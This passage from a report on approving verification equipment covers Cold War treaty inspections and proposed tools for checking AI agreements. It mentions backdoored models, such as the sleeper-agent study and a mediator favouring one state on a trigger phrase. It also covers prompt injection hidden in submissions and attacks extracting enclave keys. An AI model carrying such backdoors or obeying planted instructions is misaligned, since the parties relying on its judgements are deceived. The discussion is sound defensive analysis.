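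The refusal probably didn't prevent any Russian flights. Routine flights had already stopped for all of 2018 because Georgia and Russia disagreed about Russian observers on flights over Georgia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. An approved aircraft was of little use while the members could not agree on a flight schedule. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left about a year later.

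### The Trilateral Initiative

The most ambitious attempt at joint approval never led to a real inspection. On 17 September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years*). They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two states no longer needed for weapons, without its inspectors learning any weapon secrets.

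The negotiators considered having the IAEA confirm that an object was a particular type of warhead, but settled for something easier. Shea, who ran the IAEA's part of the project throughout, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they looked for a measuring technique that could not pick up any secrets and found none, so they chose to put ordinary sensors behind an information barrier.

The resulting device tested whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240), and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. For each test, it showed a green light for yes and a red light for no. It also had a secure mode that disabled the device if anyone opened it.

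The negotiators had serious trouble with inspector authentication. Mayhew (2021) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, American or Russian experts would have examined it using secret methods, and the agency would then have had to make sure that they had not altered it. If the experts rejected the device, they might not have said why or even returned it. The three parties concluded that they would have to design, build, test and keep checking the equipment together.

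They ran out of time to do this. Shea blames some of the slow progress on "highly arcane technical differences" and on a separate American-Russian plutonium agreement in 2000, which drew away political attention. By November 2001 the two states had nearly agreed on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors. The project ended in September 2002.

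Its final report said the working group had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the agency from doing the job. This was too optimistic if it was meant to include trust in the equipment. At a 2014 seminar, Shea himself listed instrument authentication among the unresolved issues, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have solved it with more time.

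American and Russian laboratories kept working on the device after the project ended. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and tested it again in 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. It took 12 or 13 years from the project's launch to produce a prototype that Russian officials would accept, although for much of that time no government was pressing for a result. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device before using it.

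### Why the times differ so much

| Equipment | Time | Clock starts | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape measure and rod at Magna | About 5 weeks | INF Treaty takes effect | None, since the treaty set a 30-day wait |
| X-ray scanner at Votkinsk | 22 months | INF Treaty takes effect | Construction, complexity, disputes over procedures |
| START neutron detectors | 30 days for a model, 5 for each set (limits) | Host receives the equipment | New models needed a new agreement |
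| Tu-214ON aircraft | 4 to 5 months | Russia begins certification | American refusal, for the last 13 days |
| Trilateral Initiative's plutonium detector | 12 to 13 years to a demonstration, never authenticated by the IAEA | Project begins | Authentication, then loss of political support |

Approval was quick when diplomats had already agreed on the exact equipment and given the reviewers a deadline. The START reviewers had 30 days, while the Pentagon's rules set no limit for most authorizing officials. But the START reviewers only had to examine a neutron counter, and the same deadline for a more complicated device might have led to more refusals.

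Reciprocal inspections also gave each side a reason to be fair. A Russian official who rejected an American detector without good cause could expect trouble when Russia next presented its own. This worked less well at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union was not seeking American approval for anything as complicated.

These cases probably make joint approval look easier than it is. All but the Trilateral Initiative come from signed treaties, and negotiators tend to leave out equipment they don't expect the other side to accept.

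### Warhead inspections and the end of New START

The United States has continued to develop devices that could measure warheads directly. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Arms Control* (September 2023), officials considered the simplest verification tools largely proven or already in use under New START. More intrusive tools, such as devices that measure a weapon's radiation signature, "may require 5 to 10 more years of development".

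That estimate covers only development, which would finish between 2028 and 2033. A rival state would then still have to certify the devices for its own sites. If American laboratories develop a device alone, they would skip the joint development that begins the Los Alamos method. Russian experts would then have to check a finished American product for hidden functions, and might well ask for a new design.

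The opportunities to try out such equipment have since disappeared. Russia stopped carrying out some of its New START obligations in 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation. The United States responded that year by halting some of its own obligations, including verification measures. The treaty expired in February 2026. Hours later, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, according to QNA's *US, Russia Agree to Resume Military Dialogue Following New Start Expiration*. Such talks don't give inspectors a right to enter either country's bases.

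In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note that nothing had replaced the treaty as of April 2026. They warn that future negotiators may lack the skills to agree on verification. Many of the people who settled the details of detectors and scanners did so in the 1980s and 1990s, and their successors have had few chances to learn by doing this work.

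## What AI verification tools and mediators would have to pass

A device that checks how a state uses its AI chips would need the same two reviews as a warhead detector. The host's experts would look for leaks, and the inspectors' experts would look for tampering. No such device is publicly known to have passed both. But in the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI asked Washington to help develop such tools.

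### The July 2026 appeal

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast AI companies automate their own research. They fear that AI systems could soon design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

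The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it.

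The signatories named no particular tools, but their reasoning implies a need for verification. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too. The signatories did not discuss who would approve the equipment that provided this proof.

China and the United States later agreed, in September, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This is a much easier step because a communication channel doesn't require either side to let the other's devices into its data centres.

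### What inspectors would have to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that a state is using its declared chips as it claims and that it is doing no undeclared AI work, in either known or hidden data centres. The paper focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

They describe six ways to check an agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle work by itself, but they expect that a state could get around the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

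The approvals a device needs will depend heavily on where it is installed. An American data centre that does only commercial work needs no authority to operate, so its owner could accept a foreign device if the treaty and American law allowed it. If a data centre also serves the Pentagon, officials have already approved its servers and connections, and they might treat the device as a significant change. A tap in Google's commercial cloud, for example, might be attached to equipment that also carries military information.

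*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) assumes that a treaty might have to cover even the AI systems of armies and intelligence agencies. It also advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would avoid many approvals, but inspectors would then worry that the other state had moved forbidden work to the sites they could not enter.

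### Security features inside chips

Some AI chips already have security features useful for verification. With secure boot, a chip checks that its basic software is approved before running it. Confidential computing encrypts a job's data so that other software on the machine can't read it, and lets the chip prove which program it is running. A chip with both features could keep a signed log of its work for inspectors to analyse.

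A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave inspectors with the smallest margin of error. But they would be very hard to approve, because an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and a reviewer would have to rule out a hidden function in any part of it. One unsolved problem is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Nvidia would also have to let a rival government's experts study that design, and it has strong commercial reasons to refuse.

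Existing chip protections are not strong enough for this job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (March 2026) warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. States might therefore have to replace many of the chips they already own.

Chinese officials have already objected to features of this kind. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials have good reason to see a location signal as a foreign tracking device, even if an inspector regards it as verification.

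American reviewers would worry most about features that can also switch a chip off, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to prevent adversaries from switching off military AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This would give Washington a veto, but its reviewers would still have to make sure that nobody could bypass that veto.

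### Network taps

AI chips that work together on one model constantly exchange data. A network tap copies this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the work the state has declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

The host has reason to object, because the traffic may contain the model's weights, its training data or its users' questions, and a spy would want much the same access as an inspector. To reduce this risk, the tap could store only hashes of the traffic while the host kept the data. Inspectors would later choose some of the hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data for analysis in a secure place. If the host supplied altered data, its hashes would not match the stored ones.

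Even if the tap works perfectly, inspectors don't yet have a reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a group of chips ran only the declared job.

A more ambitious device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could record the contents of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Inspectors would welcome that protection, but a military authorizing official would have to consider what a false alarm could do during an operation.

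Scher and Thiergart also discuss the much simpler approach of slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. An outside link of one gigabit per second would be ample for sending text to thousands of users, but sharing updates for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take almost four and a half hours per exchange.

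Reviewers could understand such a limit fairly easily, and inspectors would not need to see the host's code. But training methods that exchange data less often would weaken it. It also wouldn't address the signatories' main fear very well, because a model can do AI research by writing text and code, and the slow link would still carry both.

### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter is more like the neutron counters of the 1990s than a tap or a chip is. It measures one quantity, and each state could build its own copy. Inspectors would use it for "compute accounting", which means adding up the work the chips did and comparing the total with what the state declared.

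A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 5,000 chips for 30 days, or 3.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of the data centre's chip-hours, only 1.08 million are unaccounted for, which is too few for the run. But four such data centres would leave 4.32 million unaccounted for, so a state could hide the run by splitting it across them. Scher and Thiergart expect progress in this kind of distributed training to make verification harder.

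A state could also cheat by declaring a legitimate job and running it inefficiently. The meter would show that the chips were busy, but inspectors might not realise that better code would have finished the job in half the time. Among the unsolved problems, Baker and colleagues therefore include estimating how efficiently each job could run and how much power it should use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably identify what a state was running if it was trying to deceive inspectors.

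A host could certify a meter more easily than a tap, but officials might still refuse to allow a meter in a classified building. Security agencies have known for decades that electrical signals on a power line can reveal what a machine is processing, and American rules for classified sites guard against such leaks. A meter that took a reading once a minute would reveal much less than one that took thousands per second, though it would also give inspectors less evidence.

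### Trusted clusters

Data from taps and sensors is of little use until somebody analyses it. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers physically secured by both states, could do this analysis. It could also re-run part of the declared work and check that the results match.

The cluster could be much smaller than the data centre it checked, because re-running 1% of the work of 10,000 chips would take about 100 similar chips. If the host had falsified 100 segments of its records, a random 1% check would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 300 false segments, the chance would rise to 95%. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might design code and data to fool such partial checks, and they consider detecting this another open problem.

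Approving the cluster would be difficult because it would hold what the host most wants to protect, including its training code and models. Harack and colleagues consider putting it in a neutral place, but the host would then have to send those secrets abroad. If the cluster stayed in the host's territory, the inspectors would have to trust computers in a building controlled by a rival.

The cluster would probably need the same models of chip as the data centre, because calculations on different chips can give slightly different results. A cluster that checked both countries might therefore contain Nvidia and Huawei chips, and each government would distrust one of them. Both countries' limits on foreign engineers would also make staffing difficult. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

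### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence

Measures that rely on people need little or no equipment approval. MIRI says inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. The cameras would need checking, but American inspectors had closed-circuit television at Votkinsk within a year of arriving.

Governments would still have to change some of their own rules. An employee who tells foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison in either country, so a whistleblower programme needs a legal exception for specified reports. Inspectors who interview staff need visas, access to the site and some assurance that the host won't punish people for honest answers.

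These methods are more familiar than the hardware, but it is hard to know how well they would work. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well the people being interviewed can lie. A state can gather intelligence without its rival's permission, but an agency that finds a violation may be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

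| Tool | Main problem for the host's reviewers | Main problem for the inspectors' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Hidden functions, location tracking, remote shutdown | Confirming that the chip matches its design and still holds its key safely |
| Network taps | Access to weights, data and users' questions | Proving from the traffic that no other job ran |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electrical signals that reveal secret work | Inefficient or faked jobs that hide spare capacity |
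| Trusted clusters | Code and models in a place the rival can enter | Chips and a building that the host may control |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Legal exceptions to secrecy | Loyal staff who lie or stay silent |
| National intelligence | None, since the host does not approve it | Evidence that is hard to show to others |

### Do the published timelines include approval?

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research and development. The main exception among the more technical methods was a version of FlexHEG, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. They call their estimates "R&D timelines", so the two years seem to cover only engineering, not host certification or inspector authentication.

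Harack and colleagues' estimate is harder to interpret. They think states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made", and they rate such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would involve special hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides had checked. Installing the hardware would require the host's permission, so the estimate may assume that approval happens during that time. But it includes no separate period for approval, and the researchers chose five years as a condition for their comparison, not as a forecast based on earlier projects.

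Both estimates also depend on funding and staff that were still missing in the summer of 2026. If engineers had started on the FlexHEG design when Scher and Thiergart published their report, the two years would have ended in November 2026. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged that none of the main verification technologies was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide worked on them. The two-year estimate could still be right, but anyone using it should count from when a well-funded team begins work.

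### Pilots and proposed funding in 2026

The known pilots are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two of them in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo's own system uses network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the work to check the results. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification devices on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

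Amodo has a commercial interest in the field and does not name the government behind that team. Lucid's arrangement is still sensible, because a company that tests its own device may be reluctant to look for its worst faults. American reviewers might be able to reuse some of the results, but Chinese reviewers would probably want to repeat the tests themselves on devices they had chosen.

IFP proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would provide test equipment, offer prizes and coordinate construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. Philanthropists would provide some of the funding.

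IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to look for ways to cheat the verifiable data centre. The agencies' experts are well suited to the work, and their findings could reassure an American authorizing official. But a spy agency that discovers a weakness in equipment bound for China has a reason to keep it secret. Chinese officials would know this, and could also read IFP's recommendations for tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies.

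Joint research would meet this objection better. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The researchers say that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and talks with public authorities. The Los Alamos method also starts with joint development, which lets each side raise objections before the device is finished.

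### How an AI mediator would work

The tools described so far measure what chips do. Some questions also need judgement, such as whether a research project breaks the spirit of an agreement. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed using AI for this. In confidential monitoring, an AI system would read sensitive information and report only whether the parties were keeping their agreement. In automated negotiation, AI systems would learn what each party privately wanted and look for a deal that suited both.

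IFP describes a similar "AI inspector", which would read a state's sensitive files, give the shortest useful answer and then wipe its memory. A human inspector can't forget what they have read, so this would be an advantage if both states could be sure the wiping worked.

Most designs put the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A session might go like this:

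1. Experts from both states examine the model and the program around it, agree on a final version and record its hash.
2. The enclave loads that version, computes the hash again and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Each state checks the attestation, then encrypts its information so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The model reads both sets of information and produces an answer in an agreed form.
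5. The enclave releases the answer and erases everything else.

Even a correct answer from a mediator can reveal one side's limit to the other. Suppose two states are negotiating an equal cut in the computing power they use for automated AI research. State A wants a cut of at least 20%, and state B will accept at most 30%. The mediator proposes 25%, the midpoint. If A knows that the mediator chose the midpoint, it can work out that B would have accepted 30%.

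The mediator could reveal less by reporting only whether a deal was possible. But if A could keep submitting different figures, it could find B's limit to within one percentage point from seven yes-or-no answers. The two states would therefore have to limit the number of sessions, whatever model they used.

The states also wouldn't need AI for such a simple comparison. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two parties can compare secret numbers without revealing them to each other or to a third party. A language model would be useful only if the states had to compare long documents or weigh several vague aims, and its answers are hardest to check on those tasks.

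### What reviewers would object to

The mediator would hold secrets from both states. American officials can decide to share classified information with a foreign government, but here they would be entering it into a system on the promise that the other government would never see it. If the information came from spies or intercepted messages, the intelligence agencies would also have to approve the system. Chinese secrecy officials would face the same decision about China's secrets. Neither country's published rules seem to have been written for such a system.

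Trusting the enclave requires trusting the maker of its chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the best-known chips with these protections, are all American. Chinese reviewers would have to believe that none of them had kept a copy of the secret key, and that the US government could not force a company to sign a false attestation. American reviewers would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip.

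Anyone with physical access to the machine may be able to attack it. In October 2025 academic researchers revealed an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted the keys used for attestation, which could let them make an unprotected AI job look like a protected one. A national intelligence agency could presumably do more. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against states.

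Even a genuine attestation proves only that the agreed model is running. Whoever trained that model could have hidden behaviours in it, and an assessor can't find every one by reading its weights. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A mediator could similarly be fair in every test but favour one state when a particular phrase appeared.

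The states could also try to manipulate the mediator. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the documents they read. In a 300-page submission, one state might hide a sentence telling the model to reveal the other side's limit or to overlook a violation.

The mediator does badly against the Los Alamos rules for joint equipment. A large language model is not simple, nobody fully understands it, and attestation needs the kind of secret key that the rules forbid. The mediator does have an advantage over neutron counters, no two of which are exactly alike, because two copies of a model can be identical in every bit and a hash will show it.

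### Designs that would be easier to approve

Both states could agree to limit the mediator's output, for example to "yes" or "no" answers to 20 questions about an agreement. Even if someone had tampered with the model, those answers could carry at most 20 bits of information, far too little to leak a document. A 500-word summary could contain much more hidden information. But limiting the output doesn't prevent wrong answers, and a single false "yes" could conceal a serious violation.

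Open weights would make it easier to trust the supplier. Experts in both countries could test the model for months on their own computers, using their own secrets, and no company could change it afterwards. But each state could practise in private until it found a document that reliably fooled the model. The states could make this harder by choosing one of several models at random just before a session, though they would have to approve all of them first.

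People could check each answer before the enclave released it. This works well if the answer concerns only one state, because that state's officials can look for secrets and stop the release. But an American who checked a proposed deal for American secrets might learn Chinese ones. A fixed form with a few permitted answers would mostly avoid this. The reviewers would also have to be allowed to block a release without giving a reason, which a state could abuse to hide bad news.

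The most promising design for negotiation may be to give each state a separate model. The United States and China, for example, would each run their own model on their own classified network, and officials would read every message before it left. Each government could approve its model under its existing rules, and neither would have to trust the other's chips or training. The two sides would need to agree only on how to exchange messages, as diplomats have done for centuries.

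The drawback of separate models is that no system would see both sides' secrets. Each state could instruct its model to bluff, just as it can instruct a human negotiator, and the states might miss a deal that a shared mediator would have found. Separate models also can't do confidential monitoring on their own. An American model can't determine what happened in a Chinese data centre from messages that Chinese officials have written or cleared, so the United States would still need evidence from a tap, a sensor or an inspector inside.

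## Estimating the delay when two states must approve

A tool shared by the United States and China would have to wait for the slower government to approve it, while each could approve a model of its own at its own pace. There is no public record of two rival states approving an AI tool together, so nobody can measure the delay, but a simple calculation can show how the two waits would combine. The calculation is this reference's illustration, and most of its inputs are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

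### Two approvals at once

Let J be the time that engineers from both states need to design the tool together, and let A and B be the times that the two governments need to approve it. If both reviews start on the day the design is finished, the total is J plus the larger of A and B. If one government won't start until the other has approved the tool, the total is J + A + B.

Nobody knows A or B in advance. Suppose that each averages 12 months, that neither affects the other, and that both follow an exponential distribution. The chance of approval in the coming month then stays the same however long the package has already waited, which fairly describes a queue with no deadline. With two governments that could each sign at any time, the first approval arrives after six months on average. The other government then takes another 12 months on average, so the expected wait for both is 18 months.

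Each government has a 63% chance of finishing within 12 months, so the chance that both do is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The slower approval has a 10% chance of taking about three years or more.

The 12-month average falls within the six months to two years that a first American approval probably takes. China publishes nothing comparable for military systems, so the estimate uses the same figure for both countries only for convenience. The Pentagon may have better American data. Holland & Knight note that the January 2026 strategy calls for monthly reports on how fast the department's priority AI projects deploy their tools.

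The exponential distribution also allows an approval to arrive in a week, which is unlikely for a tool that a rival helped to build. If each approval were equally likely to take any time from six months to two years, the expected wait for both would again be 18 months, but the chance of finishing both within 12 months would be only 11%. This suggests that 40% may be too optimistic. The expected waits match partly by coincidence, because a single approval averages 15 months under the second assumption.

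The two waits would probably not be independent either. A summit that made the tool a priority could speed up both reviews, and a flaw in the shared design could delay both. If the waits tend to be short or long together, whichever government approves first spends less time waiting for the other. If the two approvals always arrived together, requiring the second would add no delay.

Faster approval in one state could also mean slower approval in the other. If American officials approved a tool unusually fast, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had found a way to exploit it, and take longer to review it themselves.

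| Assumption (each approval averages 12 months unless stated) | Expected wait for all approvals | Chance that all arrive within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 months | 40% |
| Always arrive together | 12 months | 63% |
| As opposed as possible | About 20 months | 26% |
| One state waits for the other to finish | 24 months | 26% |
| One state averages 24 months | 28 months | 25% |
| A third state must also approve | 22 months | 25% |

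Faster approval in one country shortens the expected wait for both approvals by less than the time that country saves. If the United States halved its average to six months and China stayed at 12, the expected wait would fall from 18 months to 14. If China averaged 24 months, the same American reform would cut the wait from 28 months to about 25.

All these figures apply only if both governments eventually approve the tool. If each had an 80% chance of approving it and the two decisions were independent, there would be a 64% chance that both would approve.

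### When one state sends the tool back

One government may approve the tool only if the engineers change it, and the other government then has to review the change. Each such round adds the redesign time plus another max(A, B).

For example, Chinese reviewers might ask the engineers to replace an American chip with a Chinese one. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how American export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they should not rely on any other power in sectors critical to national security. American reviewers would then have to examine the Chinese chip, and might well want something else changed in return.

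Two full rounds would take 36 months on average and three would take 54, even if the redesigns took no time. The time for joint design, J, is added to that. Harack and colleagues think it would take "a few years" of serious effort before states could verify rules on AI work in data centres, so two years would be a low estimate for J. If J is 24 months, the total is 42 months with one round and 78 with three.

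Later rounds should be shorter if reviewers can check only what has changed. If each government needed only three months on average to check a new chip, the second round would add four and a half months instead of 18. Such a short review is realistic for a device made of separate modules but much less so for a retrained language model, so a mediator is more likely than a meter to go through several full rounds.

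### How old the approved version would be

Reviewers also have to keep up with new versions. Suppose a company releases a new version every v months and approval takes r months. If reviewers start on each version the day it comes out, it is r months old when it enters use. The next version replaces it v months later, when it is r + v months old, so its average age in use is r + v/2 months.

If a new version comes out every three months and approval takes 12 months, the version in use is 13.5 months old on average, and four newer versions are already out. If joint approval takes 18 months, the average age is 19.5 months and six newer versions are out.

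The three-month gap between releases is an assumption, and OpenAI released new versions faster than that in 2026. If releases come every two months and approval takes 12 months, the average age of the version in use falls only slightly, to 13 months, but there are six newer versions instead of four. The version in use would be much younger only if approval took less time.

The formula optimistically assumes that the reviewers can work on four versions at once. If they could review only one at a time, each approved version would stay in use for a year. It would be 12 months old when approved and 24 months old when replaced, for an average age of 18 months, even if a brand-new release was always ready when the reviewers became free.

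### Why age hurts a mediator more than a sensor

A power meter can still be accurate five years after officials approve it if both sides recalibrate it, because the definition of a kilowatt doesn't change.

The limit that inspectors use the meter to check does become outdated. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that more efficient training could let a permitted run produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. He adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run. If developers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after 18 months a run just over a third the size of the limit could achieve what originally took a run at the limit. But diplomats could lower the limit without replacing the meter, so neither country would have to approve a new device.

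A mediator's judgement is the part that becomes outdated. Each state could use the newest models to draft its submissions and to search for arguments or hidden instructions that fool the older mediator. An old mediator might also fail to see that a new training method broke the agreement, even if a state described it honestly, because researchers invented the method after the mediator's training ended. The states could give it newer documents, but that wouldn't make it better at reasoning about them.

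Daley writes about monitoring, not mediators, but he describes the same difficulty: AI is the subject of the agreement, a tool for checking it, and a means of evading it. Progress that makes evasion easier would do the most damage when the checking tool does not improve.

Researchers have had longer to find an old model's faults, and a simple task such as comparing two lists of chips doesn't need the latest model. An old model becomes a problem when the mediator has to interpret long documents from a party that wants to mislead it.

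### Ways to shorten the wait

The states could freeze one version of the tool and go through joint approval only once. Experts in both countries could then keep testing that version while it was in use. This is clearly the best choice for a meter. But a mediator that was a year old at approval and then served for three years would be four years old by the end, with 16 newer versions out if releases came every three months. Pentagon officials would also find it hard to reconcile such a long freeze with their own policy. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the view that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The states could compromise by freezing each version for a year while they reviewed its replacement, which would keep the average age at about 18 months.

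Keeping the tool off classified networks would avoid the intelligence agencies' separate approval and the need for specially accredited rooms, but there would still be some wait. ChatGPT Mil handles only unclassified work, and Defense One reported that it still went through "months of security testing".

The data might not stay unclassified either. Daley points out that a series of harmless-looking usage reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Officials who noticed this might classify the tool's records, and the tool would then need the approvals its designers had tried to avoid. A mediator has a more basic problem, because it can't compare secrets it isn't allowed to read.

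If the shared machine were at a neutral site, neither state would have to connect it to its own networks. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre, which could in principle be in a third country. But approving the transfer of secrets abroad could be harder than approving a machine at home, and somebody would have to protect the site from both states' intelligence services. The host country might also want to approve the tool. If its approval also averaged 12 months, the expected wait would rise from 18 months to 22, so a neutral site would save time only if it made the two main reviews considerably easier.

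Approving components before any treaty looks more promising. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this work with helping later arms control agreements. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that early research can make later agreements on AI easier by reducing costs and security concerns.

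In the model, early work completes J and part of A and B before the treaty is signed. If the design were finished by then and each government needed only another two months on average, the expected wait after signing would be three months instead of 42.

This might not work so well, for several reasons. American officials approve a tool for a particular use, and before a treaty there is no such use for them to approve. An authority to operate lasts three years at most, so an early one could expire before the diplomats finished. Negotiators might also decide to measure something else. Testing before a treaty can also be slow. In Daley's own example, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades on methods that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

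Daley therefore wants short testing cycles that researchers can revise, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. He proposes testing each device for "filterability", the inspected state's ability to check what the device collected, kept and disclosed. A device that passed would still need an authority to operate, but each government's reviewers would start with evidence about the leaks that worry them most.

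Emergency waivers are the quickest option and the riskiest. According to Air University, Hegseth has said that barriers such as the authority to operate are "now treated as operational risks". He has a team that can waive the department's own rules, but an American waiver would not speed up China's review. If A fell to zero and B still averaged 12 months, the expected wait would drop from 18 months to 12.

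If both leaders waived their reviews, the tool might enter use within days. But a host that skipped its review could lose secrets, and inspectors who skipped theirs could believe a rigged result. A safer waiver would move the tool to the front of the queue and drop duplicate paperwork while keeping the tests. Experts settled the dispute over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk in only five days once their governments had sent them there.

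### Preparing for a crisis

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, that governments that adopt AI slowly now are more likely to adopt it recklessly later. Pressure to automate keeps growing while an agency holds back. After a conspicuous failure or a sudden change in priorities, its leaders demand AI at once, and staff who have little experience with it cut back on testing and security. By then the models may be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy badly. Fewer companies may also be selling them, which would weaken the agency's bargaining position.

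She also expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards when they are short of time, so she prefers a few strong ones that are easy to follow. To prepare for a rush, she suggests keeping teams of experts on standby who could join the government quickly, and having outsiders build tools in advance, including ways to verify how states use AI chips.

The model's numbers fit her concern. If a crisis made two states want a shared tool within three months, and each approval still took an average of 12 months, the chance of getting both in time would be about 5%. Leaders would have to waive the reviews or do without the tool.

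A tool built outside government would not be ready to use in a crisis. Officials would still have to buy it, approve it and train people to use it. That could take as long as building their own, because writing the software is not the slowest part.

This reply holds for a finished program that no official has examined. It is weaker if the builders have already taken the tool through part of the process, and Vaintrob does recommend going through authorization early. If each government had only two months of work left on average, the chance of getting both approvals within three months would rise from 5% to about 60%. Outside preparation would therefore help much more if authorizing officials and their Chinese counterparts took part. These officials would need permission and staff to work on a tool that nobody had yet ordered.

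Vaintrob's claim that gradual adoption is safer rests more on reasoning than on data. The Pentagon replaced Claude hurriedly, with no published test results. That is consistent with her claim, but it is one case, and the staff involved already knew how to use language models.

Her essay also predates GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon is no longer slow to adopt chatbots. But adopting chatbots gives officials little practice at approving a device that a rival helped to design, so the risk of a rush may have fallen for office work but hardly at all for verification.

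### Is political will the real limit?

These delays may not matter yet, because Washington and Beijing appear not to have agreed on any limit that a tool could verify. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

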